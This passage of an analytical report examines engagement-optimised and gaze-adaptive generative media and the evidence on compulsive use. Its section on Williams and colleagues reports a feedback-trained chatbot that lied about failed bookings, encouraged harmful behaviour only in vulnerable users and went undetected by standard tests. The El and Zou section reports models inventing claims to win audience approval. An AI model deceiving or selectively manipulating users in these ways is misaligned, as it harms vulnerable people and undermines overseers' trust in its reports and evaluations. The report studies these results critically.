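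The researchers first trained a neural network on recordings from 74 people. The network used 21 measures of the eyes and seven of heart rate and skin conductance to classify the game as too easy, just right or too difficult. The researchers then recruited 54 new players and had usable data from 51. Each player did both tasks twice, once with the network adjusting the difficulty after each level and once with the difficulty adjusted according to the player's own rating. They played eight one-minute levels each time.

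The network's prediction matched the player's rating only 36.7% of the time, down from 52.3% when the team tested it on the original recordings. Random guessing among the three answers would match 33% of the time. But players rated about 57% of the levels "just right", so a program that always gave that answer would have matched far more often than the network did. This is partly because the researchers had trained the network to catch the two extremes. Accuracy for individual players ranged from 6% to 59%.

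Despite this, the network and the players ended up with nearly the same difficulty in the simpler task, with cubes 1.76 and 1.79 seconds apart. Szczepaniak and colleagues take this as a sign that the network had captured the general trend in mental load, but the rules of the game could also explain it. Each set of eight levels started with cubes 2.6 seconds apart, and the interval then changed from one level to the next. "Too easy" shortened it by 0.3 seconds, "too difficult" lengthened it by 0.3, and even "just right" shortened it by 0.1. A program that always answered "just right" would have reached 1.9 seconds by the eighth level without measuring mental load.

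When players had to do sums as well, the network set harder levels than they chose for themselves, at 1.73 seconds instead of 1.98, a modest difference of 0.33 standard deviations. Szczepaniak and colleagues argue that people underestimate what they can manage, since scores adjusted for difficulty were no worse. That may be true, but the network's most common mistake, on 30% of all levels, was to classify a level as too easy when the player thought it just right, and each such mistake made the next level harder.

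Adapting the game to eye and body measurements produced no measurable gain over asking players how hard it felt. Players did equally well on difficulty-adjusted scores, reported similar workloads and improved at the same rate under both methods. This is a demanding comparison, because a player's own opinion is good evidence of whether a game feels too hard. The result suggests that gaze sensing is worth having mainly when a system is designed to respond without the user noticing, since a system meant to help its user can often just ask.

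One problem with the network was that it applied one scale to everybody. *CLAd-VR* (2025), a design for teaching machining in virtual reality, sets separate thresholds for each trainee during calibration and then sorts mental load into low, optimal and high. That might help with people whose eyes or pulse are unusual, but it would also add a setup step that makers of entertainment products would probably want to avoid.

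### A plan to win attention back with jokes

*Towards Attention-Aware Large Language Models*, published in November 2025, proposes a chatbot but reports no results. The chatbot would sort its user into one of five states: high attention, stable attention, dropping attention, overload or distraction. A user in the high-attention state would get long, technical answers. When attention dropped, the chatbot would shorten its paragraphs and try to revive curiosity with humour or an unexpected question. For a distracted user, it would add pulsing icons and "Did you know?" facts.

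Apart from using pulsing icons, a good teacher ordinarily does these things. A designer who wanted to keep someone chatting would choose them too, and the proposal lists user engagement among the outcomes to improve. But a user who seems overloaded would get a simpler answer and encouragement to take a break.

The plan is to train the classifier on ten students and then compare the adaptive chatbot with an ordinary one in a group of twenty. In training, each state has its own task, such as reading a technical passage for high attention, copying out a sentence for dropping attention, or doing timed sums while memorizing words for overload. People's eyes move differently when copying than when reading, whatever their state of mind, so the classifier might learn to recognize the task instead of the state. Szczepaniak and colleagues make the same criticism of earlier research on mental load.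 The planned pop-up questions about attention and a check of the labels by two trained raters should catch some of the errors.

If the trial goes ahead, its result will also depend on the tasks. The twenty students will make decisions, solve problems, debate and look for information in one 90-minute visit. An unexpected question might be welcome in a debate but irritate someone who just wants a fact.

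### From the laboratory to an evening's viewing

A few projects are closer to leisure uses. *Eye2Recall* (2025) describes a system that talked with 12 older adults about photographs and chose its questions according to where they looked. Most were satisfied, and one said the system helped sustain engagement, but two doubted that the questions reflected their gaze. Measured engagement stayed level over five photographs, but without a comparison group, this could mean either that the questions prevented boredom or that they had no effect. *Gaze into Legends*, by Feng and Cai, describes a virtual reality storytelling artwork that combines gaze control with a chatbot, and reports no measured outcomes.

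There is no good estimate of how large the effect might be for entertainment. The only large increase in time spent was the museum's doubling, and the extra text could explain much of that. Small studies are also bad at detecting modest effects. With eight people per group, a difference usually has to exceed one standard deviation to be statistically significant, so the effects that reach significance tend to look very large. If visit lengths normally vary as much as they did among visitors with fixed labels, a study would need about 190 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% increase. An increase of that size would matter a great deal to a video platform, but none of these experiments was large enough to detect it reliably.

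The experiments were also short. Museum visits averaged under 15 minutes, and each part of the cube game lasted eight minutes. None of the 16 museum visitors had used virtual reality more than once or twice before, so the novelty of the headset may have kept some of them there. With repeated use, the novelty could fade within a week, or a system could get better at holding someone's attention as it learned about them. Finding out which would require repeated sessions, but each person in the museum study had only one.

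It is hard to say whether an entertainment loop would do better or worse. Much of the evidence comes from people who had a text to read or a game to complete, and MindPilot's volunteers were told to look at every picture. Someone at home can leave at any moment, which makes attention harder to hold. But the researchers used mild methods, such as shortening a label, adding a summary or asking a question about biology, and most of them would have counted it a failure if people had stayed longer and learned nothing. A company optimizing for watch time could use suspense, faces, noise and the viewer's own name, and test them on thousands of people at once.

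## Generators already tuned to audience response

Meta has already tuned a generator on the behaviour of a large audience, using clicks instead of gaze. In November 2023 it gave Facebook advertisers a tool that suggests variations on the ad text they type in, and they choose up to five to run. The tool's first models learned by imitating example ads. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor called AdLlama, which was trained to write text that people would click on.

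### Ad text trained on clicks

Many advertisers had already been testing several texts with the same picture and the same target audience. Meta's records therefore contained pairs of ads that differed only in their wording. Jiang and colleagues marked the text with the higher click rate as the preferred one and trained a reward model on these pairs, much as developers train one on people's choices between two chatbot answers. They then adjusted the generator to maximize

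reward(text) − β × drift − α × length

Drift measures how far the new model's writing has moved from the old model's. The length penalty is there because the model tended to write too much without it.

In a ten-week trial from February to April 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 advertisers in the United States either AdLlama or an improved imitation model. The click rate was 6.7% higher with AdLlama, at about 3.3% compared with 3.1%, or two extra clicks per thousand views. The 95% confidence interval for the increase, calculated from the published standard error, runs from under 1% to about 13%, so the gain is probably real but its size is uncertain.

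Advertisers with AdLlama also created more variations, 19.9 on average compared with 16.8, although they did not create more ads. Facebook's delivery system favours the variations that perform best, and more variations give it more to choose from. Some of the extra clicks may therefore come from better selection rather than better writing.

Jiang and colleagues treat purchases as the real goal, but they trained on clicks as a proxy because purchases are rare and give a noisy signal. The trial can't show whether the people who clicked were glad they did.

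AdLlama learned from old records in a single round, not from the clicks on its own ads. Jiang and colleagues suggest training it on those clicks next, which would let it try kinds of text that no advertiser had written and keep the ones that worked. This would create a learning loop like the one in the cookery programme, except that the signal would be clicks, and it would come from a whole audience instead of one viewer.

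### Replies chosen to keep people talking

Chai Research runs an app where people chat with characters who act as friends, mentors or fictional heroes. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) tried to make those conversations longer and bring more users back. A language model tuned on novels, but not on engagement, wrote four candidate replies to each message, and a separate reward model picked the one to send.

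The reward model learned from two things that users did anyway. They either kept talking after a reply or stopped, and they sometimes pressed a button to get a different reply. In a 30-day trial, the team compared three versions of the reward model with a chatbot that had none:

| The reward model favours replies after which the user | Conversation length | Users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
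| Keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| Doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Does both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The version trained only to keep people talking produced the longest conversations but the smallest gain in returning users, 12.1%. The version trained to avoid unwanted replies barely lengthened conversations, but its gain in returning users was about twice as large, at 24.7%. These gains have a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the difference between 24.7% and 30.3% may be chance. The difference between 12.1% and 24.7% is less likely to be chance, and it fits the argument by Kleinberg and colleagues that longer sessions can be a bad sign. But people can also return often to something that does them no good, and the trial did not measure whether users were better off.

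These are relative gains. If 10 in 100 users would have come back on day 30 without a reward model, a 30.3% gain means about 13.

In other tests on the app, ten times as much training data added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while a reward model ten times as large added about 5. A company with many users therefore has an advantage that is hard to match with a bigger model. One second of artificial delay shortened conversations by 3%, and two seconds by 6%, so a generator that needs extra time to tailor its output could lose some of what the tailoring gains.

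Some of the smaller results deserve caution because Irvine and colleagues left the letter X in place of several numbers in the paper. They planned next to use new conversations to retrain the generator and the reward model in turn, a process they called a data fly-wheel.

### Learning whom to mislead

A generator retrained on its users' reactions might learn to please them by harmful means. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using a chatbot that learned from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The chatbot was an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 that its makers had trained to be safe, and other language models played the users. After each batch of conversations, the researchers retrained the chatbot on those with especially good or bad ratings.

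Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the user asked for a ticket and the booking software failed without the user seeing it. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In another, users talked about a temptation such as drug use or theft, and the chatbot learned to encourage them.

At first, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for conversations that resemble therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore reduced the share of such users in those conversations to 2%. Background descriptions made these users seem gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other 98% seemed independent. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% and to give the others sound advice. It did so even when the descriptions no longer said that the vulnerable users were gullible.

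An invented example shows why average ratings would hardly reveal this. Suppose 70% of ordinary users approve of sound advice but only 10% approve of harmful encouragement, while for vulnerable users the figures are 50% and 90%. If 2% of users are vulnerable, the approval rates are:

| Policy | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 69.6% |
| Harmful encouragement for everyone | 11.6% |
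| Harmful encouragement for vulnerable users only | 70.4% |

Training pushes toward targeting because it gives the highest score. A manager would see approval rise by less than a point and have no reason to worry.

Standard tests did not catch the problem either. The chatbot trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same as the original on measures of toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Mixing in ordinary safety training, even as up to three quarters of the training data, improved models' scores on such tests but removed little of the harm. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations before training often helped more. But in the booking task, the chatbot trained on filtered conversations stopped lying about bookings and instead talked users out of making them, which is harder to detect.

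The researchers wrote the vulnerability into the simulated users, so the experiment shows what training can do when a few people reward harmful replies, but not how many real people would reward them. Ratings are also a different signal from gaze. Still, a gaze-driven content loop would have information about the individual user, which the chatbot needed for targeting.

Williams and colleagues found less support for the idea that long-term planning makes manipulation worse. When they trained over as many as ten steps of conversation, training became unstable and harm did not increase much compared with one or two steps. They blame their training method and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective, but their experiment did not show this.

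### Models competing for an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied what happens when models compete for approval. They had two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the version the majority chose. The more successful of their two methods also trained the model to predict what the simulated people thought of each version.

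The table gives the results for that method. A separate model, GPT-4o, flagged false claims in the output. The second audience consisted of simulated people described by traits such as age and income instead of by short biographies.

| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | False claims before training | False claims after training | Relative change | Relative change, second audience |
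|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% | +40% | +6% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14% | +47% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% | +27% | +8% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26% | +2% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% | +189% | +77% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% | −29% | −3% |

The largest increase, a 189% rise in disinformation, occurred in one model on one task, and the other model became more truthful on the same task. Most of the increases are small in absolute terms. Llama, for example, produced about three more misleading sales pitches per thousand. Some results depended heavily on the audience, but populist language in campaign statements was one of the more consistent effects, rising by about 10% on average with the first audience and 19% with the second.

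"Disinformation" is a strong word for some of what the researchers counted. In one example, a news story reported that a bombing had killed at least 78 people, and the trained model wrote 80. A sales example is more troubling, because the model made up the claim that a watch case was silicone. The models had instructions to stay truthful.

A plausible explanation is that the simulated audience couldn't check claims, so an invented detail made a pitch more vivid and carried no penalty. El and Zou note that real users have outside knowledge and might punish invented claims, which would reduce the effect.

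The researchers tested one result on people. Participants compared pairs of sales pitches, one written by Llama before training and one after, and preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). This is close to the simulation's 55.9% and is good evidence that a model can learn from simulated people how to persuade real ones. It doesn't show that people preferred the false claims, because GPT-4o flagged none in most of the trained model's pitches.

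El and Zou tried to train an OpenAI model on the election task through OpenAI's own service, which rejected the job because of its political content. They found no comparable block on training for sales or social media engagement.

Both studies used small models that are now well behind the best, and whose safety training may have been easier to undo. But a more capable model should be better at working out what an audience wants. Neither study can show which difference matters more.

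### What advertisers pay for

Advertising gives companies a reason to tune media this way. Jiang and colleagues cite a forecast that worldwide spending on online advertising would reach $513 billion in 2025, or 63% of all advertising revenue. Advertisers usually pay for views or clicks, but an ad can count as viewed while the user looks at something else.

Some advertisers therefore also compare ads by how long people look at them, typically using estimates from panels of volunteers whose eyes a research firm has tracked. The basic calculation is

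cost per second of attention = price per 1,000 views / (1,000 × share who look × average seconds of looking)

An ad that costs more per view can cost less per second of attention. Suppose one ad costs $5 per thousand views, and 40% of people look at it for an average of 1.5 seconds. A thousand views then provide 600 seconds of attention at about 0.8 cents per second. Another ad costs $8 per thousand views, but 80% of people look at it for an average of three seconds, which provides 2,400 seconds at about 0.3 cents per second.

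A buyer can use this to avoid paying for ads that nobody sees, without needing a camera on the viewer's device. But a platform that earns more for each second of looking also has a reason to generate whatever people look at longest, whether or not they find it useful.

### Gaze in a patent application

Eye tracking would replace the panel's estimate with a measurement of the actual viewer. Snap, which makes Snapchat, has applied for a patent on feeding such measurements to a generative model in smart glasses. The application, *Temporal context from eye tracking for generative ai* (published 19 March 2026), describes glasses that record where the wearer looks and how wide their pupils are. The system infers what the wearer is attending to or trying to do, then passes that inference to the model along with an image of the scene.

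Most of the claims are about improving the model's answers. If the wearer keeps rereading a passage, the system treats it as hard to understand and has the model give that passage more weight. If someone asks to change an object in view, the system uses their gaze to work out which part they mean. In one claim, the glasses show fewer notifications when the pupils suggest a heavy mental load, which is the opposite of trying to hold the wearer's attention.

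Another claim would be easier to adapt for advertising. The system keeps a list of objects the wearer has looked at for long enough. Once enough of them belong to the same class, it displays information about those objects without being asked. Someone who had looked at several pairs of shoes in shop windows might then see information about shoes. Snap's claims don't mention advertising here or describe checking whether the information held the wearer's gaze and adjusting the next output to hold it longer.

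A patent application shows that a company is interested in an idea, but many such ideas never become products. As of December 2026, no known product uses gaze to adjust generated content so that it holds attention. Companies could still be testing this privately, since they may not publish a test until long after it ends. Meta's AdLlama trial ended in April 2024, and the paper describing it appeared more than a year later.

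### Generated video feeds

Companies have already built scrolling feeds for generated video, though these feeds don't use gaze data. Meta launched one called Vibes in September 2025. OpenAI announced its own app, Sora, a few days later in *Sora 2 is here* (2025), but closed the product on 26 April 2026.

OpenAI closed its Sora video model and TikTok-like app mainly because of cost. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* describes the closure as part of a cull of side projects that used a lot of server capacity, and notes that Google and xAI carried on with video. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling*, reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he became "addicted" to TikTok while researching it for Sora and once scrolled for three hours on a Saturday. Her headline implies that OpenAI closed Sora for the same reason, but her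 report, like The Information's, attributes the closure to computing demands.

Sora may return in a different form. OpenAI was in talks in October to hand the model to a start-up that would sell tools to professional film-makers, according to *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora* (杨, 2026), a Chinese report based on The Information's story. The start-up's founders include the film producer Jeffrey Katzenberg and Sora's former head of research. The two sides had not agreed terms, and it was unclear whether the start-up would get the model itself.

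Sora's closure is therefore weak evidence about whether people want to watch generated feeds, but better evidence that the feeds are expensive to run, as the bills for Infinite Slop also suggest. A text ad costs almost nothing to generate and can earn money from every click, so it's not surprising that the largest published trial of a generator tuned to its audience used short text ads.

### Many uploads, few plays

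AI music offers a better test of demand because it is cheap to generate and people upload it in huge quantities. Deezer, a French streaming service, uses software to detect tracks made entirely by AI. Its *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026) reports that these tracks made up about 44% of daily uploads in April 2026. *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026), also from Deezer, reports that by June their share had passed half at its peak, or about 90,000 tracks a day. Yet they accounted for only 1% to 3% of streams.

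Bots generated much of that small share. Deezer found that up to 85% of streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, compared with 8% for its whole catalogue. If AI tracks get 2% of streams and 85% of those are fraudulent, genuine listening to AI tracks makes up only 0.3% of all streams. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) also found no sustained rise in listening to match the rise in uploads.

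These figures overstate how badly AI music does with listeners. Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, and credits this for their low share of streams. New uploads also compete with decades of familiar songs, and most new tracks by human musicians probably get few plays too. A fairer comparison would use AI and human tracks uploaded in the same month and recommended equally, but Deezer has not published one.

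Listeners may also be hearing more AI music than they realize. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that 74% of streaming users thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music. But among more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026, nearly 57% had at least one fully AI-generated track in their library.

The survey and the streaming data, which shows a low share of streams, can both be right because one AI track is enough for a person to be counted. If a typical library held 500 songs and AI tracks were scattered through libraries at random, an AI share of only about 0.17% of all songs would leave 57% of people with at least one.

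AI music's low share of plays is probably not due to its sound alone. In an earlier survey for Deezer, 97% of people failed to tell AI music from human music in a blind test with three songs. Many people don't want AI music, and 41% of streaming users in the 2026 survey said they would like to filter it out. Wendel (2026) reports in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* that Deezer plans to add a switch for this before the end of the year.

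Generated music shows that flooding a service with material doesn't guarantee an audience, but it is a limited guide to gaze-driven content loops. Uploaders mostly made the tracks in bulk, often to collect fraudulent royalties, and a finished track can't change when a listener loses interest. Chai's chatbot, by contrast, wrote several replies for each person and sent the one most likely to keep that person talking, and its users stayed longer.

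## Evidence on attention-holding media and compulsive use

People who spend hours on a chatbot or a video feed may simply enjoy it, but their use is compulsive if they want to stop and keep going anyway. Khraishi, Iglesias and colleagues (2025) predict that generated media will make compulsive use far more common. Their position paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, *Real-Time Hyper-Personalized Generative AI Should Be Regulated*, compares such media to "digital heroin" and calls for government controls like those on addictive substances.

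### The "digital heroin" argument

Brunelle, in *NeurIPS 2025*, took notes on the talk that accompanied the paper. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Feeds of short videos already lead to compulsive use.
2. Generators will soon be able to make a video for one viewer, register the reaction and adjust the video within seconds.
3. Companies earn more when people use their products more, so they will tune generators to maximize use.
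4. Generated media will therefore create a stronger dependence than feeds do, especially among adolescents.

Brunelle's notes include the line "Addiction is an optimizer's shortcut to maximizing engagement." If compulsive users watch the most, a system rewarded for watch time will tend to find whatever makes users compulsive. A generator could do this using only swipes and pauses, but eye tracking would give it a quicker and more detailed signal.

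The conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption that compulsion grows as content responds faster and fits the viewer more closely. Without it, generated media might be no worse than TikTok, even if feeds are compulsive, generators are fast and companies are greedy. Most of the available research concerns the claim that feeds are compulsive.

### Short video, attention and mood

In *Feeds, feelings, and focus* (2025), Lan Nguyen and colleagues reviewed 71 studies of short video with 98,299 participants. Heavier users tended to have poorer attention (r = −0.38) and poorer inhibitory control, the ability to hold back an impulse (r = −0.41). They also tended to have poorer mental health, but this link was weaker overall (r = −0.21) and strongest for stress (−0.34) and anxiety (−0.33). The correlation r runs from −1 to 1, and its square gives the share of the variation in one measure that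 goes along with the other, so about 14% of the variation in attention goes along with how heavily people use short video.

Brown (2025), in *Study: Short-Form Video Isn't Rotting Your Brain*, points out that the result for cognition comes from only 14 studies, all of them from China. She also shows how much the correlations depend on the way researchers measured use:

| Measure of use | Correlation with cognition | Correlation with mental health |
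|---|---|---|
| Time spent watching | −0.20 | −0.10 (not significant) |
| Emotional attachment to the apps | −0.55 | −0.14 |
| Habitual, uncontrollable use | −0.37 | −0.32 |
| All measures together | −0.34 | −0.21 |

Brown argues that if the videos themselves were doing the damage, the time people spend watching them would matter more than it appears to. That's reasonable, but the studies probably understate the correlation with viewing time. Many of them relied on people's own estimates of their viewing, which can be inaccurate, as Dolan (2025) notes in *Large meta-analysis links TikTok and Instagram Reels*. Random errors in those estimates weaken the correlation. If the estimates had a correlation of only 0.5 with true viewing time, a true correlation of −0.40 would appear as −0.20.

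The figures for uncontrollable use may be too high. Someone with poor self-control will naturally agree with questionnaire items about failing to control their use of an app. A questionnaire about compulsive viewing and a test of inhibitory control partly measure the same thing, so their scores would correlate even if the videos had no effect.

Most of the studies also measured each person only once, so they can't show what caused what. A man may open TikTok at work because he was already struggling to concentrate. Bad sleep could both weaken his concentration and leave him awake at night, using his phone.

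Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Association Between Short-Form Video Use and Mental Health*, separated problematic use from routine use, measured by time or frequency. The 58 studies they analyzed covered 96,676 people, and 55 came from China, so the evidence probably overlaps a good deal with Nguyen's. Across all measures, use had a correlation of 0.26 with anxiety. For routine use alone, the correlation was −0.02 (95% confidence interval −0.18 to 0.14). People who feel unable to control their viewing therefore tend to feel worse, but the evidence supports much weaker conclusions about people who merely watch a lot.

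### When people stop

Experiments can separate cause from effect by randomly choosing who stops using a platform. Allcott, Stroud and Tucker (2025) reported two large experiments that did this in the weeks before the 2020 US election. Some people deactivated Facebook or Instagram for six weeks, while a control group did so for only the first week. Leaving Facebook for the full period improved people's scores on a combined index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved them by 0.041.

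These effects are very small. An improvement of 0.060 standard deviations would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Reason (2025) pointed out that the Instagram result was also not statistically significant after a correction for testing several outcomes.

A small average can hide a large effect on a few people. If one user in ten improved by half a standard deviation and the rest by a hundredth, the average improvement would be about 0.06 standard deviations. Exploratory subgroup results suggest that the Facebook effect came mainly from people over 35 and the Instagram effect from women under 25, but age and sex are poor predictors of who uses an app compulsively.

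The experiments are also a rough test of the comparison with heroin, since people who stop taking heroin usually feel ill. People who left these apps ended up feeling slightly better on average. However, both groups spent the first week off the apps, so a few days of irritability at the start would have affected both and not shown up as a difference between them.

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) report another experiment from 2020. They tested about 2,000 American adults for habit and lack of self-control, using a different method for each.

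To test whether social media use is habit-forming, researchers paid people to cut down for a time, then measured their use after the payments ended. The reduction outlasted the payments, as it would if use were partly habitual. For example, suppose a person's daily use is 30 minutes plus three quarters of the previous day's use, so that it settles at 120 minutes. If payments hold it at 60 minutes and then stop, use will be 75 minutes the next day and 86 the day after, and will take about eight days to get within six minutes of the old level. Without any habit, it would return to 120 minutes at once.

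To test self-control, the researchers let people limit their own future screen time. Someone who used an app exactly as much as they wanted would gain nothing from a limit, though a few might set one to please the researchers. Having the option substantially reduced use. The researchers fitted a model to all these results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, or about 37 minutes of a two-hour daily total. They round this to about a third in their later summary, also called *Digital addiction*.

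This is the best evidence here that feeds lead people to do more than they want to, though it also implies that people would choose most of their use anyway. The participants took little account of how habits form and only partly recognized their own lack of self-control, so they may lack the foresight that makes users quit in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues.

### Immediate effects on memory and attention

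Good trials of the immediate effects of a session of short videos are harder to find. Much of the interest is in prospective memory, the ability to remember to do something at the right moment, such as taking a pan off the heat. Researchers can test it by telling people to press a key whenever a certain word appears, giving them a break with or without short videos, and counting how often they forget. According to *The Influence of Short-Video Usage on Prospective Memory*, the videos might do harm because watching for a cue takes sustained attention, which constant switching between clips may disrupt.

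*Taming the endless scroll?* (Ebster, Lauerer and colleagues, 2026) cites research that links this rapid switching to poorer prospective memory. It also describes an EEG study in which 29 Austrian university students looked for rare white circles among frequent triangles. Students who watched more than four hours of short video a day had a weaker P300 (p = 0.013), a brain response that appears about 300 milliseconds after a rare event and tends to reflect attention. But the study compared 14 heavy users with 15 others, grouped by their own estimates of how much they watched, so, like the surveys, it can't show whether heavy viewing caused the difference.

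A video's content can affect viewers within a single session. Dolan describes an experiment by Hogg and Blackburn in which women felt worse about their bodies immediately after watching pro-anorexia content on TikTok, and some measures got worse even after neutral videos. This is a risk for a loop that selects whatever people look at, but a short-lived drop in mood or memory is much less serious than lasting damage. In *How TikTok-style videos keep human brains hooked on content* (DW, 2026), Ebster says there isn't enough evidence to conclude that short-video platforms cause "brainrot".

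### Whether to call it addiction

The main diagnostic manuals do not recognize social media addiction. Researchers usually measure it with questionnaires, such as the Bergen Social Media Addiction Scale, adapted from those for other addictions. The Bergen scale's items cover thinking about social media constantly, using it to improve one's mood, needing more of it over time, feeling bad without it, letting it get in the way of other activities, and failing to cut down.

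Questionnaires like this can make an ordinary enthusiasm look like an illness. A keen gardener may think about her garden all day, dig to cheer herself up, take on a bigger plot every year and become restless in January. She has four of the six signs but doesn't need treatment. Addiction, unlike enthusiasm, involves harm and loss of control. In Pondering AI's *Regulating Addictive AI with Robert Mahari*, Mahari says that definitions of addiction usually require both a recurring behaviour and negative consequences. He worries about AI entertainment and finds it easy to see how personalized generated content would produce the behaviour.

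Much of the popular case for using the word "addiction" rests on dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. The psychiatrist Anna Lembke told DW that endless scrolling makes the brain respond less to similar rewards, so people need more videos, or more extreme ones, to feel the same. This would be tolerance, as with a drug. But dopamine also helps people learn which cues predict good or bad outcomes, as Satel (2026) explains in *Can You Really Be Addicted to Social Media*, so a rise in dopamine during a video is not in itself a sign of addiction.

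Gunschera, Mehrhof and colleagues (2026) tested the comparison with drugs more directly in *Does social media use show established neurocognitive signatures of addiction?* According to a leading theory, repeated drug use makes people want the drug more and more, while their enjoyment of it stays level or falls. In the first of two experiments, 95 adults aged 18 to 27 repeatedly chose whether to make an effort to earn time on TikTok or, in another session, on Netflix. The researchers used these choices to estimate how much people wanted each app, and asked them how much they enjoyed it.

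People enjoyed TikTok less than Netflix but did not want it more. The gap between wanting and enjoyment that the theory predicts did appear, but because of low enjoyment rather than strong wanting.

The second experiment compared 122 people who said they felt addicted to TikTok with 113 who said they did not. Both groups worked for access to ordinary TikTok and to a version in black and white with no sound. An addicted person would be expected to keep working for a reward even after it lost its appeal. The self-described addicts showed no more sign of this than the others, and they did not want TikTok more. They enjoyed the ordinary version more, and lost more of that enjoyment when the colour and sound were removed. Scores on the Bergen scale were not related to any of the three signs of addiction that the team tested.

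The evidence is weaker than this summary might suggest. The results were only about three times as likely if people wanted TikTok and Netflix equally as if they didn't, and only one and a half times as likely if the two groups wanted TikTok equally as if they didn't. Oddly, removing the colour and sound cut enjoyment by nearly one standard deviation but did not reduce wanting in the sample as a whole. Perhaps nobody's motivation depends much on enjoyment. Or perhaps the measure of wanting, which was designed to capture a general willingness to make an effort whatever the reward, is too insensitive to detect the effect in anyone, addicted or not.

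The task also measured how hard people would work to start watching, but many people who complain about feeds have trouble stopping, and a gaze-driven content loop acts on someone who has already started. Gunschera and colleagues accept that people who feel unable to control their use may need help, but doubt that treatments borrowed from drug addiction, such as complete abstinence, are appropriate.

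The same dispute now extends to generative AI. *Brainrot* (2026) treats addiction as an overlooked risk and describes a proposal by Kooli and colleagues for a new diagnosis, "Generative AI Addiction Syndrome", defined by compulsive use that harms people's thinking, emotions and social lives. *Emotionally Vulnerable Subtype of Internet Gaming Disorder* (2025) cites this proposal alongside a warning by Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues against rushing to call AI use an addiction. By then, researchers had published at least four scales intended to measure AI addiction. A scale can't establish that the condition exists, because some people will score high on any set of questions.

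In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 334 Reddit entries about addictive chatbot use and found symptoms that matched those in research on addiction. Some people had become absorbed in role-play, some in a relationship with an artificial companion, and others in an endless series of questions and answers. In all three cases, users could get exactly what they wanted with almost no effort. People who post about their addiction on Reddit are not typical users, so the study shows what compulsive use can be like but not how common it is.

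A researcher in Claims Journal's *If AI Is Addictive, Where Does The Responsibility Lie* (2026) acknowledges that the science is unsettled and that some colleagues prefer the term "problematic use", though his own team sees addictive properties in AI. "Problematic use" seems the better term for now because it covers loss of control and harm to daily life, for which there is evidence, without implying that a video affects the brain as heroin does. The harm can still be serious, as when someone loses four hours of sleep a night to a chatbot.

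### From feeds to generated media

Evidence about feeds supports a modest version of the claim that they lead to compulsive use. Generation shortens the time it takes to make new clips, which is otherwise days. It does not shorten the feed's response time, which is already seconds because the feed chooses the next clip as soon as the viewer swipes. The benefit to a platform therefore depends on how often the right clip for a viewer does not exist yet.

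Some experts expect a large benefit. The neuroscientist Ben Rein told DW that "personalization is the engine" of a feed's appeal, and that AI will probably bring what people see closer to what they would enjoy. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Video Platforms Will Make TikTok Look Tame* cites the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's argument that a platform could optimize generated videos directly for people's preferences instead of guessing from views and comments. But as MindPilot's designers found, nobody can calculate a gradient through a person. A platform would still have to guess from behaviour, though it could then act on its guesses more freely.

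Whether companies gain from longer use depends on how they charge. An advertising business usually gains, as long as an extra hour brings in more than it costs, but a company that charges a flat fee can lose money. Hardware for one of Runway's live characters costs an estimated $12 an hour, so a customer who paid $20 a month would become unprofitable after an hour and 40 minutes. A company in that position would want customers who keep paying and seldom watch. The company's incentives would change if hardware became much cheaper, or if it sold viewing by the minute.

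The prediction of stronger dependence has the least evidence. A closer fit could even shorten viewing, because someone who gets exactly the programme he wanted may be satisfied sooner than someone still scrolling for it. The Reddit accounts collected by Shen and colleagues suggest the opposite for some chatbot users, who blamed their dependence on getting exactly what they asked for. *Emotionally Vulnerable Subtype of Internet Gaming Disorder* cites research, including a four-week trial with nearly 1,000 people, in which heavier ChatGPT use was associated with more loneliness and emotional dependence. This is another correlation, and lonely people may simply talk to chatbots more.

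No known study has followed people who used a gaze-driven content loop for weeks or months. Researchers have not measured whether such a loop increases viewing after the novelty wears off, whether people find it harder to stop using than an ordinary feed, or how they feel when they no longer have it. "Digital heroin" may be a reasonable forecast, but the comparison implies a medical certainty that the evidence does not support.

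### Influence that viewers do not notice

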